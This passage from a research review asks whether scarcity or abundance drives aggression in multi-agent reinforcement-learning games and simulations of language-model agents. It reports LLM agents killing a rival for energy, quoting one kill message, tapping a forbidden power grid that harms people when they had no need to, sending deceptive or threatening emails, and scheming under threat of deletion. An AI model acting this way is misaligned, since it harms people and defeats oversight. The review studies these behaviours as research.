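| People | Identifiable | 396 | 1,227 |

For each kind of player, the rules for apple growth were the same in both conditions. Identifiability raised the agents' income by 78 per cent and the people's by 25 per cent, mainly because they looked after the river better. In Cleanup, then, cooperation can cause abundance, so a simple correlation between abundant apples and cooperation would not show which caused the other. Both people and agents organised the work by taking turns at the river instead of dividing it into territories.

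*Gossip Agents* applied reputation to Harvest, where agents need to show restraint. Ten agents formed opinions of each other by fixed rules. An agent lost standing if it ate one of the last two apples in an observer's view, and gained standing if it stood next to such an apple and left it alone. Everyone in view lost standing when no apples remained. An agent also lost standing for firing at an agent in good standing, but not for firing at one in bad standing.

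The researchers added each agent's reputation, a score between −1 and 1, to its reward at every step. They compared agents that did not share their opinions, agents that averaged them with those of nearby agents, and agents that shared them with the whole population.

All three versions reduced over-harvesting and aggression. Agents with reputations collected more than 110 apples each, compared with about 50 for those without, and they spent less time tagged out of the game. The wider the gossip spread, the longer the orchard lasted. But when opinions reached everyone, the harvest was less equal and the agents were slightly less peaceful than under the other two versions. The paper suggests that an agent with a bad reputation then could not escape it anywhere, so others tagged it repeatedly and it had little chance to recover. Local gossip kept most of the benefit for the orchard without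 these drawbacks.

The size of the effect depends partly on the size of the bonus. An agent with a perfect reputation earns as much at each step as it would by eating an apple, and even the successful agents ate far less often than once per step, so they may have held back mostly to earn the bonus. The rules also penalised both depletion and unprovoked attacks, so the experiment cannot show whether the agents fought less because attacks hurt their reputations or because having more apples in the orchard gave them less reason to fight. Running the same agents without the rule about shooting would help separate the two explanations.

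All the gossip was truthful by design. Under these rules, a false report would reduce its victim's reward and let other agents tag the victim without losing standing.

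## Melting Pot: crowding, closed rooms and aggressive strangers

The agents in the earlier experiments mostly played with partners they had trained alongside, so the members of a peaceful group may never have met a determined attacker. Melting Pot, a suite of test games from DeepMind, tests trained agents with strangers. Some of its games combine a limited supply with a beam for attacking rivals. These games can help show whether aggression depends on how many agents compete for the supply and whether an agent can keep the others out, as well as on the size of the supply.

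### How the tests work

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021) describes tests made of two parts, a substrate and a background population. The substrate is the physical world, with its map, objects and rules. The background population is a set of separately trained agents. The agents under test can practise in the substrate without limit, but they don't meet the background population until the test, when they no longer learn. In some tests they are the majority and a few background agents join them as visitors, and in others the roles are reversed.

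The first version had 21 substrates and about 85 tests, and *Melting Pot 2.0* has more than 50 substrates and 250 tests. The main score is the average reward of the agents under test. It reflects any reward they lose to aggression but doesn't measure how often any agent attacked, so a low score alone is not evidence of fighting.

Two families of games are relevant here, Commons Harvest and Territory. Commons Harvest is a version of Harvest in which apples regrow more slowly. An empty square with one apple nearby takes 1,000 steps on average to refill, compared with 100 in the 2017 orchard. A whole episode in the 2021 version lasts 1,000 steps, so a patch with one apple left is nearly lost. In Territory, agents earn reward from sections of wall they have claimed.

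### More agents in the same orchard

Adding agents can make a resource scarcer even when the resource itself doesn't change. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* began with one agent in Commons Harvest and added others one at a time, up to seven. The map always had four large patches of apples and two small ones. After each addition, the agents trained for another 9,000 episodes of 2,000 steps, and the researchers ran the whole sequence five times.

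The orchard survived with up to four agents and collapsed with five or more. The total harvest was highest with one agent. The larger groups destroyed most of the supply, so there were fewer apples to divide among more agents.

A collapse can be sudden because one extra agent can reverse the incentive for everyone. In the small Harvest patch described earlier, taking 3 apples now destroys future harvests worth about 10. If three agents share those harvests equally, each agent's share is about 3.3 apples, so an agent does better by leaving the patch alone. With four agents, the share falls to about 2.5, and an agent does better by stripping it. The number of agents at which the incentive reverses depends on the patch.

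Group size and training time increased together in this design. The first agent had already trained for 36,000 episodes when the fifth arrived, and a group of four might also have collapsed if it had trained for longer. In a second set of runs, the researchers took agents that had trained only alone and put seven of them together at once. These groups also failed to reach a cooperative outcome. Crowding can therefore ruin the orchard even when the agents have no long history in smaller groups, but it is less certain that a group of four would avoid collapse.

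In Clean Up, Melting Pot's version of Cleanup, the researchers multiplied the growth rates of both apples and pollution by n/7 for a group of n agents. Total reward rose steadily as the group grew. The constant supply of apples per agent may not be the only reason, because agents in Clean Up, unlike those in Commons Harvest, cannot destroy the orchard by eating. Adding patches to Commons Harvest as agents joined would make the comparison fairer.

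Recordings of Clean Up also show how abundance can end cooperation. Three of the seven agents cleaned the river at the start of an episode, then left for the orchard as soon as apples appeared. They returned to cleaning only after pollution had built up and the apples had stopped growing, and they left again once apples were abundant.

In Externality Mushrooms, the study's third game, eating a mushroom makes new ones appear, so the supply grows with use. Total reward increased with group size even though nobody scaled the growth rate. Crowding is harmful when consumption reduces future supply, but not necessarily otherwise.

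All these results concern total reward. The study did not report attacks, so it is good evidence that crowding leads to over-harvesting but does not show whether crowding leads to fighting.

### How much reward agents must share

The same study measured how strong the temptation was. Its method, reward exchange, has each agent keep a share s of its own reward and divide the rest equally among the others. Agent i then receives

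R′ᵢ = sRᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × Σ Rⱼ

where Rᵢ is the reward it earned, n is the number of agents, and the sum runs over the other agents' rewards. At s = 1 the agents are fully selfish. At s = 1/n, or about 0.14 for seven agents, everyone receives the same amount.

The self-interest level is the largest s at which every agent still prefers to cooperate. The lower this level is, the more of their rewards agents must give away before they all prefer to cooperate.

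With seven agents and the same small patch, an agent that strips the patch gains 3 apples, and each of the seven loses 10/7, or about 1.4 apples, in future harvests. Before the exchange, that agent is therefore 1.6 apples better off, and each of the others is 1.4 worse off. After the exchange, its net gain is 1.6s − 1.4(1 − s), where s is the share of its own reward it keeps. This is positive only if s is above roughly 0.48, so agents that keep less do better to leave the patch alone.

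This example, which does not come from the study, also suggests how abundance might change the level:

| Value of the future harvests lost | Loss to each of seven agents | Self-interest level |
|---|---|---|
| 20 apples | 2.9 | 0.95 |
| 10 apples | 1.4 | 0.48 |
| 5 apples | 0.7 | 0.24 |
| 2 apples | 0.3 | No dilemma |

Faster regrowth raises the value of a living patch, so it moves the agents up the table and makes restraint easier. Extra patches may make restraint harder. If the agents already have more apples than they can eat, losing one patch matters little to them, and only heavy sharing would stop an agent from stripping it. With enough patches, the loss becomes smaller than the 3 apples gained, so stripping no longer harms the group.

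To estimate the level in the real games, the researchers started with seven agents that had learned to be selfish and reduced s in stages. In Commons Harvest, the group's total reward averaged 295 at s = 0.33 and 540 at s = 0.29, and further sharing brought no improvement, so they put the level between 0.29 and 0.33. At s = 0.29, an agent gives away about 71 per cent of its reward, and each of the other six receives about 12 per cent.

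For Clean Up the estimate was 0.25 to 0.29, which would make it slightly the harder dilemma, but that ranking is fragile because it depends on the cut-off for statistical significance. Total reward averaged 4,173 at s = 0.29 and 4,613 at s = 0.25, a difference with a p-value of 0.06. The researchers used a cut-off of 0.1. With the more common 0.05, both games would have had the same estimated level.

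Agents that had never learned to be selfish needed less sharing to cooperate. Groups whose agents had first trained alone also became cooperative at values of s slightly above the estimated range, though more slowly. Preventing over-harvesting in a new group may be easier than stopping it in an established one.

The researchers suggest that a system with a low self-interest level may be prone to conflict, and they name greater scarcity as a change worth testing. Until someone tests it, the link between resource supply and the self-interest level is supported only by arguments like the one above.

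### A crowd that did fight

The experiment by Khan and colleagues measured deaths, which were far more common among 630 agents than among 230 with the same amount of food. The reward scheme partly explains the difference. Agents gained 5 points for each item of food, lost 1 for dying and lost 0.1 for attacking another agent, but gained 1 for joining others in an attack.

If the agents had divided the food equally, each would have received about 3.5 points from it in the smaller group and 1.3 in the larger. The reward for one group attack was therefore less than a third of that share in the smaller group and more than three-quarters of it in the larger. Scarcity may well have made violence more attractive, but here, unlike in Gathering, the designers rewarded violence.

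Within the crowd, the agents that formed teams and attacked were those near the walls, with no food in view. Aggression therefore depended on the food within an agent's reach rather than the average supply per head. Even when the average supply is high, fighting can be the best option available in some places.

The smaller group ate all its food, leaving no surplus, and was still peaceful. Running both groups without the reward for group attacks would show how much of the killing depended on that reward.

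### Rooms that one agent can defend

Results from the 2017 walled maps suggested that an agent conserves apples it can keep for itself. Melting Pot has three maps based on that idea. Commons Harvest: Open has no barriers. In the Closed version, the apples are in rooms that one agent can defend by guarding the entrance. In the Partnership version, each room has two entrances and needs two guards.

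In 2021, Leibo and colleagues trained three kinds of selfish agent on these maps, each with a different learning algorithm, along with a prosocial version of each that learned from the group's average reward. Training lasted a billion steps. They then tested the agents with others of the same kind and with aggressive visitors, using sixteen agents in every test. The table gives the range of average apples per tested agent across the three algorithms.

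| Map and agents | Own kind only | Two aggressive visitors | Six aggressive visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, selfish | 16.1–16.3 | 16.1–16.2 | 15.9–16.7 |
| Open, prosocial | 51.2–65.7 | 16.4–24.5 | 5.5–13.4 |
| Closed, selfish | 50.6–99.4 | 47.6–96.8 | 37.0–91.4 |
| Closed, prosocial | 16.8–27.6 | 13.3–28.6 | 8.0–19.2 |

On the open map, agents that acted at random averaged 30 apples, and selfish agents collected only about half as many. The selfish agents had learned to harvest efficiently, which ruined the orchard. Even after a billion training steps, they showed no recovery like the one Perolat and colleagues saw in 2017.

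The prosocial agents did three to four times better than the selfish ones on the open map, but the selfish agents did better in the closed rooms. The prosocial agents may have been slower to learn to guard a room, because shared reward makes it harder for an agent to tell which of its own actions helped.

The two maps differ in their walls and in how easily agents can reach apples. Random agents collected 30 apples on the open map and 0.3 on the closed one, so apples are much harder to reach in the rooms. The figures can be used to compare selfish and prosocial agents within each map, but not to measure how many apples the walls save.

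As on the 2017 maps, excluding others produces inequality. *Melting Pot 2.0* notes that agents could take turns in the rooms and harvest just as much, but its designers had never seen agents learn to do so without help. Taking turns would not raise the score either, because the score is an average, which is the same whether one agent eats everything or all of them eat equally.

### When strangers arrive

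On the open map, the prosocial agents left apples to regrow, which kept the orchard full. When two of the sixteen agents were aggressive visitors, the prosocial agents' income fell by about two-thirds. With six visitors, they earned less than the selfish agents did. Their abundance had depended on every agent's restraint, and they could not protect it from a minority of unrestrained visitors.

The selfish agents on the open map lost almost nothing to the visitors because they had already stripped the orchard. In the closed rooms, selfish agents had learned to defend a supply worth keeping, and the most successful of them lost only 3 per cent of their income to two visitors and 8 per cent to six.

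The visitors on the open map both fired the beam and over-harvested, so either could have caused the losses. *Melting Pot 2.0* separates the two causes by adding a test in which the visitors strip patches but never shoot, because training penalised them for using the beam. In the closed rooms of the 2021 tests, however, the visitors generally harvested carefully once they controlled a room, so the visitors rather than the walls may explain part of the difference between the maps.

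In both versions of the open-map test, the designers expect an agent to do best by shooting visitors that come too close to a patch. Agents that never fire may be the worst at protecting a shared supply, as they were when Perolat and colleagues removed the beam from Harvest.

Aggressive strangers can seem to raise other agents' income. On the Partnership map, selfish agents trained with the standard A3C algorithm earned an average of 19.5 apples each among their own kind, 23.9 with two aggressive strangers present, 36.2 with six, and 71.6 when four of them were placed among twelve strangers. Their combined totals were 312, 335, 362 and 286, so the tested agents divided a fairly steady harvest among fewer of themselves. This would be expected if the strangers spent much of their time fighting and ate little, so that replacing tested agents with strangers had much the same effect as shrinking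 the crowd.

### Territory and the value of a neighbour's land

In Gathering, attacks became pointless when apples grew faster than an agent could eat them. In Territory, an agent's reward isn't limited by how fast it can collect resources. An agent claims a section of wall by touching it or colouring it with a beam, and in the 2021 version the section starts to yield reward after 100 steps, at an average of 0.01 points per step. The owner doesn't have to stand next to the wall or collect anything, so each additional section yields as much as the first for as long as the owner can hold it.

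Attacks are also more final, because an agent hit by the weapon is out for the rest of the episode and everything it owned becomes free to claim. If a rival owns ten sections, an attacker that takes them over at step 200 of a 1,000-step episode can expect about 70 points from them, compared with 10 points at step 800. The incentive to attack is therefore strongest early, when most of the episode's reward is still to come.

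Peace holds because fighting destroys resources. Two hits permanently destroy a section of wall. In Territory: Rooms, nine agents start in separate rooms, which provide an obvious way to divide the territory, and an invader must break through walls that would otherwise have produced reward for some agent. An agent that leaves its room to invade also leaves its own walls undefended, which gives its neighbours a reason to invade in turn.

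The 2021 tests placed one aggressor in this environment with eight agents from the same trained population. The aggressor had been trained with agents that received extra reward for shooting, though it received none itself. Five of the six populations earned between 20 and 37 per cent less with the aggressor than without it. The sixth had earned by far the least without the aggressor, but its average reward rose from 54 to 128 when the aggressor was present. The reason for this increase is unclear from the scores.

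The designers predicted that a population would do much worse if it divided the rooms fairly but "forgot self-defense". The losses fit that prediction, but nobody measured whether the agents had ever learned self-defense. They may never have learned it, or they may have defended themselves well and still lost walls in the fighting.

A harder test placed one agent from each population among eight aggressors. These agents averaged between 4 and 27 points, while an agent trained in that same situation earned 273, more than any of the six populations averaged in peace. Territory was available, partly because the aggressors often fought each other and left land unclaimed. The other agents lacked practice in this situation, which a larger supply of resources would not have given them.

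*Melting Pot 2.0* includes a scenario that comes close to testing whether extra resources can cause conflict. One of the nine agents in Territory: Rooms does nothing, so the eight active agents have nine rooms between them, or 12.5 per cent more space each. The designers warn that this "may destabilize tacit cooperation". An agent that takes the idle agent's room may have more space than it can defend, which could tempt its other neighbours to invade.

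Abundance could increase aggression when nobody owns the extra supply, because the old borders don't determine who gets it. This is the reasoning behind the test, not a result. The risk would probably be smaller if the extra supply were spread evenly over rooms that already had owners. Running the test with both unowned and evenly spread supply, and counting attacks as well as reward, would show whether this reasoning is correct.

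### Language models in Commons Harvest

In *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to run three agents in a version of Commons Harvest with two bots. The bots had learned through reinforcement learning to over-harvest and to attack anyone nearby.

The models had trouble reading the map as a grid of symbols, so the researchers described it in sentences, with coordinates and each apple's tree number. Each agent kept a memory of past events, made plans and reflected on them. It then chose a broad action, such as going to a position, exploring or immobilising another player. A game lasted up to about 100 rounds and ended early if the apples ran out. In some runs the researchers also gave the agents a personality in plain words, telling them whether to be cooperative.

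Mosquera and colleagues conclude that the agents were inclined to cooperate but did not clearly understand what effective cooperation required. In this game, the agents had to leave the last apple on each tree and attack the bots that would otherwise eat it. An agent that took "be cooperative" to mean "never attack" would leave the last apples but not protect them, and could lose the orchard.

The study is small, and its models are now several generations old. Newer models still fail to preserve the apples. All eight in the Harvest variant of *OpenSocialJax* emptied their orchard in every trial, even without hostile bots. The bots also make it hard to tell whether aggression in the 2024 game is a response to supply. An agent might fire because apples are scarce, because a bot has just attacked it, or to protect a tree for the group.

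An experimenter could separate these motives by varying the number of trees, running each version with and without the bots, and recording whom the agents attack and how many apples are in view at the time. If scarcity itself causes aggression, agents with few trees should attack each other even without the bots.

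## Language-model agents that must find energy to survive

The agents in the apple games learned to fight or to hold back over thousands of episodes. An agent run by a large language model starts with habits from the model's earlier training, largely on human writing, and in most experiments the model doesn't change while the simulation runs. At each step, the agent reads a description of its situation and replies with an action. It may keep a few notes, but it has no long record of attacks that brought in more food. If it attacks when food is short, the way people write about shortages may explain the attack just as well as any gain from it.

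These experiments therefore measure how agents respond to scarcity, not whether they learn aggression from it. They also can't reproduce the sequence seen in Harvest, where agents began fighting only after long training.

### Two agents and nothing to eat

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami adapted Sugarscape, a simulation in which simple agents compete for resources on a grid. Moving uses 2 units of energy and staying still uses 1. An agent gains 50 units when it reaches a food source and dies when its energy runs out. It can give energy to a nearby agent, or kill that agent and take its energy. The prompt explains these rules but sets no goal, not even survival.

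In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere on the map. Each could last about 20 steps by staying still. An agent that killed the other at once could last about twice as long before it starved too. The agents saw only the squares around them, so they couldn't know that there was no food to find.

Masumori and Ikegami report percentages without the number of trials, but their averages and standard deviations are consistent with six trials for each model and prompt. The table therefore shows the percentages as counts out of six. In the "game" columns, the prompt also included the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game."

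| Model | Attacked | Attacked ("game") | Shared energy | Shared energy ("game") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

Under the standard prompt, GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials and the two Gemini models in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked. One agent sent its victim the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack."

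Six trials are enough to show that some models will kill for energy in this setting, but too few to establish how often they do. A model that attacked in a third of trials would have about a 9 per cent chance of going six trials without attacking.

A larger gap is that the test had no matching pair of agents with plenty of food, so it can't measure how much of the aggression came from scarcity. The closest comparison is a longer simulation of 1,000 steps, in which food kept appearing and agents could reproduce. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked others there too, although GPT-4o also shared energy often. These models can therefore attack without extreme scarcity, but the two settings differ in too many ways to compare attack rates.

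Abundance may even give an agent in this world more reason to attack, because it can make the prize more valuable, as in the Hawk–Dove game. Unlike in Gathering, the attacker takes whatever energy the victim has saved. One agent in the food-rich simulation had 343 units, so killing it would have yielded nearly as much energy as seven sources of food. Killing a starving agent with 20 units would yield less than half as much as one source.

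*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a similar world, where language-model agents gather energy, reproduce and have limited lifespans. The agents scored higher for aggression and territorial behaviour when resources were abundant than in the other conditions. Another AI system assigned these scores by interpreting the agents' behaviour, so they are a less direct measure than a count of attacks. Still, they go against the idea that abundance reliably makes such agents less aggressive.

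Masumori and Ikegami attribute their results to a survival instinct that the models absorbed from human writing. Their second experiment makes that explanation less convincing, because it suggests that avoiding death and being willing to kill are separate tendencies. They told agents to fetch a treasure, and in one version the route crossed poison that the prompt described as deadly. If a general drive to stay alive caused the attacks, the models that attacked should also have avoided the poison. GPT-4o mostly did. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had attacked in half of its trials, followed the instruction despite the poison every time, while Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had never attacked, usually did not.

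### One sentence in the prompt

The extra sentence about a game did not change the energy supply, but GPT-4o attacked in only one trial with it, compared with five without it. With so few trials, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 8 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, while Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked as often as before.

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's aggression may reflect a real survival instinct, because it weakened when the prompt described the situation as a game. A simpler explanation is that this description changed the kind of scene the model was responding to, and that different models associate different behaviour with games. Either way, the effect of an energy shortage on a given model can vary with the prompt's wording, although in preliminary tests, replacing "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack"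 produced similar behaviour.

*MemeEconomy* (2026) found a framing effect in the other direction with newer models. Its agents try to earn a return in a simulated economy where some choices are harmful. When the researchers presented the situation as desperate, the share of harmful choices rose by about 22 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 19 for Gemini 3 Flash. The agents chose the more harmful strategy immediately, without first losing money or seeing others profit from harm.

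Across models and conditions, agents that made fewer harmful choices generally earned more, with a correlation of 0.37. Unlike the learning agents in Gathering, a language-model agent may therefore cause harm because the situation sounds desperate, even when restraint would earn it more.

Threats to an agent's survival don't always have this effect. *SurvAIval* (2026) cites tests in which a threat of deletion increased scheming by Gemini 3 Pro, but in a different setting, a notice of permanent termination had no clear effect on how often agents broke rules.

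These results complicate any experiment on abundance, because a language-model agent learns about its supply from text. An experimenter who reduces the supply usually changes the description too, and the wording may affect the agent more than the shortage does.

### Using a forbidden supply without needing it

Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) test the effect of supply most directly in *Survival at Any Cost?* Their simulation, DECIDE-SIM, places four copies of the same model in a building for 13 turns. Each agent needs 12.5 units of power to survive all 13. Agents can draw power from a shared battery, and those that meet at a discussion table can give each other power.

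Agents can also draw on a forbidden source, the city's power grid, which provides 10 units per tap and never runs out. According to the prompt, the grid powers hospitals and homes, and tapping it directly harms people and is a major ethical violation. Unlike the Sugarscape prompt, this one also gives each agent the primary goal of surviving.

At the low supply level, each agent starts with 10 units and the battery holds another 10, so all four can survive if each draws exactly 2.5. Each agent starts with 15 units at the medium level and 30 at the high level, so nobody needs the battery or the grid at either level. The table shows how many times the four agents together tapped the grid, averaged over ten runs at each level.

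| Model | High supply | Medium supply | Low supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.9 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9 | 5.9 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.2 | 9.6 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 18.0 | 23.2 | 21.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 |
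| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 |

Mohammadi and Yavari found that supply made a significant difference to violations in five of the eleven models: the last four in the table and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B. The Gemini model's violations rose only from zero to about one per run. The effect was clearest in Qwen 2.5 72B, whose violations rose from 19.7 to 31.3 per run as supply fell.

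Abundance reduced the harm for these models but did not come close to ending it. At the high level, the four models that used the grid most still tapped it between 18 and 27 times per run, although every agent could have survived by doing nothing. Violations varied far more between models than between supply levels. The average across all eleven models rose from 11.2 violations per run at the high level to 14.4 at the low level, while individual models ranged from 0 to 26.6 at the high level alone.

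Most of the increase for Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemini 2.0 Flash came between the high and medium levels, where no agent needed extra power, so need can't explain this part of the increase. One possible cause is a warning that the simulation displays when an agent has less than 5 units, which says the agent is in "a personal crisis". An agent that took no extra power would see this warning near the end of the run at the medium level, even though it had enough power to finish, but would never see it at the high level.

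Some agents also misjudged whether they had enough power. In a log that appears to come from the medium level, a Gemini 2.0 Flash agent wrote on turn 5, "My power is at 16, which is dangerously low." It needed fewer than 10 of those units to reach the end. Spare supply can restrain such an agent only if the agent recognises that it has enough.

Agents in DECIDE-SIM can't attack each other, and the people they can harm are outside the building. Because the grid is unlimited, agents that tap it don't compete for it, so they can escape their own shortage by harming the people outside. A rise in violations is evidence that scarcity can weaken a model's restraint, but not that it makes agents fight. The battery also never recharges, so the simulation can't show whether agents would over-harvest a supply that regrows, such as the energy reserve in the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues.

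Agents that showed restraint towards people didn't necessarily cooperate with each other. Agents of every model rarely or never gave each other power. At the low level, only 45 per cent of the Claude 3.5 Haiku agents and 40 per cent of the Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B agents survived, although dividing the battery equally would have saved them all.

Mohammadi and Yavari then tried to reduce the violations in two of the worst models without adding power. After an agent tapped the grid, they told it in its next prompts that it felt strong guilt and an urge to put things right. After it cooperated, they gave it a similar message about satisfaction.

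| Model and condition | High supply | Low supply |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B, no messages | 19.7 | 31.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, with messages | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, no messages | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, with messages | 4.8 | 8.2 |

The messages reduced violations more than extra power did. For Qwen, they cut violations at the low supply level by 78 per cent, while moving from low to high supply without them cut violations by 37 per cent. Extra power still helped when the messages were in place, and both models then tapped the grid about half as often at the high level as at the low one.

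Timing also seems to matter. When the prompt included the directions about guilt from the start, Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well at the low level, with 8.5 violations, but Qwen still committed 20.8. Some agents accounted for guilt in advance, planning to tap the grid first and make up for it later.

### Fewer jobs and low stock

Agents may also respond to scarcity by hindering or misleading their competitors. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026) tested this with five small models that use energy to generate text. Larger models use more energy for each piece of text. The agents earn energy by doing jobs, which are exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units. An agent that runs out of energy stops working until another agent donates some.

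Halving the number of jobs from 12 to 6 per round had mixed effects. When the agents' goal was to maximise their own energy, the three smallest models survived all 30 rounds with either number of jobs. With fewer jobs, the Qwen3-8B agent stayed active for an average of 9.2 rounds, down from 14.0, but the Qwen3.5-9B agent stayed active for 7.2, up from 5.2. These averages come from only five runs, which varied a great deal. Agents also spent less energy choosing a job, perhaps because there were fewer to consider.

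The shortage was mild, since six jobs still left one for each agent, but agents competed more for the better jobs. Under the same selfish goal, they chose the same job and risked splitting the reward 17.2 times per run, up from 12.8.

In a separate experiment, an agent could spend 10 units to sabotage a job so that whoever completed it earned nothing. Only the Qwen3-8B agent did so, four times, and only when its goal was to maximise its own energy. Hansen and colleagues conclude that agents rarely choose direct interference, but they offered sabotage only when all 12 jobs were available. Sabotage also used up the agent's turn and brought it no energy, so a selfish agent had almost no reason to choose it. The result therefore doesn't show what agents would do if jobs were scarce and removing a competitor's job were profitable.

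When the goal was to maximise the group's energy, agents donated energy to revive others, and one spent 29 per cent of its actions doing so. When the researchers stopped deducting extra energy from larger models, every agent had enough and none donated. An experimenter who counts acts of help may therefore find a rich group less cooperative than a poor one only because its members don't need help.

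A study of simulated commerce links scarcity more directly to harmful behaviour towards competitors. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) examined 2,583 emails between agents that each ran a vending-machine business for a simulated year. A language model classified 12.6 per cent of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained false claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to fix prices. About two-thirds of these were false claims.

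Emails from agents with low stock had 1.58 times the odds of being misaligned compared with emails from well-stocked agents. If 10 in 100 emails from well-stocked agents were misaligned, that would correspond to about 15 in 100 from agents with low stock. The estimate fell to 1.36 and 1.31 when two other language models classified the emails, and to 1.10 when Li and colleagues counted only the emails that all three models had flagged. In all three cases, the margin of error includes 1, which would mean no effect.

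The study found no link between falling revenue and misaligned emails, but it could test this on only 196 emails. The recipient's earlier behaviour was a firmer predictor. The odds of an email being misaligned were 1.65 times as high if the recipient had recently sent the writer a misaligned email, and this association held up in the study's other checks. An agent's hostility may therefore depend as much on how other agents treat it as on its own resources.

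Low stock might lead an agent to lie to obtain goods, or it might only distract the agent from checking its facts. The main classifier found no stated intention to mislead in the reasoning behind any of the 131 false claims it examined. The reasoning records were summaries and could have left such intentions out, but some of the apparent dishonesty is probably carelessness. The study is also observational, so randomly giving some agents extra stock would better test whether scarcity causes the emails.

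Unlike the shooting in Harvest, misaligned emails became less common over time, with the odds falling by about 10 per cent every 30 simulated days. The agents weren't trained during that year, so they had no comparable chance to get better at harming each other.

### Tests on newer models

Newer models have since replaced all those tested in the Sugarscape and DECIDE-SIM studies. The commerce study includes later models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, but these are also older than the Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 agents that emptied their orchards in *OpenSocialJax*. Nobody appears to have repeated the two-agent starvation test with current models, so its attack rates are evidence only about 2025 models.

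*Emergence World* (2026) used somewhat newer models in a richer setting. It simulated five towns with the same map and tools and ten agents each. Four towns each ran on a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5-mini, Grok 4.1 Fast or Gemini 3 Flash), and the fifth mixed several. According to Euronews' *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds* (2026), the agents had to earn energy, and the rules prohibited theft, violence and hoarding.

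Angelo (2026) reports in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* that the Grok agents committed about 180 crimes and died out within four days, while Claude's town was the safest. The towns had the same rules for obtaining energy, so those rules alone can't explain the difference. Each model had only one town, so some of the difference may be due to chance. But the result agrees with DECIDE-SIM, where the choice of model mattered more than the amount of power.

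Newer models may also respond to scarcity by making rules. In *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026), agents with separate programming tasks and deadlines negotiated for time on one shared machine. They bid for time from a limited budget of credits and could send each other private messages. Across eight models and more than 1,500 records of their work, the newer and more capable models more often created informal rules, such as repaying favours, and kept to them in later tasks. Some agents let a competitor go first because its deadline was close. One honoured an earlier deal to its own disadvantage, explaining that a commitment has to hold even then.

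In some of these arrangements, agents formed coalitions that gave machine time to a favoured partner over competitors with similar needs. An agent shut out this way is in a similar position to the harvesters excluded from the walled orchards, although nobody has attacked it. Machine time was always scarce in these experiments, so they don't show whether the coalitions would break up if there were enough for everyone. Kumar and colleagues also cite a case outside their simulation where coding agents shut down another program's work to free a resource for themselves, which is closer to tagging.

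## Language-model agents that share a renewable supply

Several experiments from 2026 give language-model agents a shared supply that regrows, like the orchard that trained agents stripped in Harvest. DECIDE-SIM and the two-agent starvation test, in which some models killed for energy, had no such supply. The most useful of the 2026 experiments vary only how much the supply can provide.

These experiments measure over-use, expulsion by vote and overload. None of them lets one agent attack another at will, so they are better tests of whether abundance reduces harm in general than of whether it reduces aggression.

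### A reserve that refills fastest when half full

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues published their study of a shared energy reserve in July 2026. In each run, four copies of one model each manage the electricity of one site. A site needs 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) every night and has a surplus of 7.25 kWh every day. An agent that stores all of its surplus is still 2.75 kWh short and can request the difference from the reserve. If all four agents store their full surplus, they are short a total of 11 kWh per round.

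The reserve holds up to 60 kWh, starts half full and refills each day by a logistic rule, which biologists also use for fish stocks:

regrowth = r × S × (1 − S/K)

Here S is the energy in the reserve, K is its capacity and r is the growth rate. With r at 0.733, the rule gives:

| Energy in the reserve (kWh) | Regrowth that day (kWh) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6.1 |
| 20 | 9.8 |
| 30 | 11.0 |
| 40 | 9.8 |
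| 50 | 6.1 |
| 60 | 0 |

The reserve regrows slowly when it is nearly empty, because it has little to grow from, and when it is nearly full, because it has little room to grow. Regrowth peaks at half of capacity, where it equals rK/4, which here is 0.733 × 60 ÷ 4, or 11 kWh. This peak is the maximum sustainable yield, the most that users can take every round without running the stock down. Below half of capacity, each further withdrawal also reduces regrowth, so a steady demand drains the reserve faster and faster.

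In this example, the demand-to-yield ratio (what the agents lack per round divided by this maximum) is 11 ÷ 11, or 1. Changing the growth rate moved the ratio from 0.8 to 1.2. They scored each run by its reserve gap, which is the average shortfall below the halfway level divided by that level. A gap of 0 means the reserve never closed a round below that level, and a gap of 1 would mean it was always empty.

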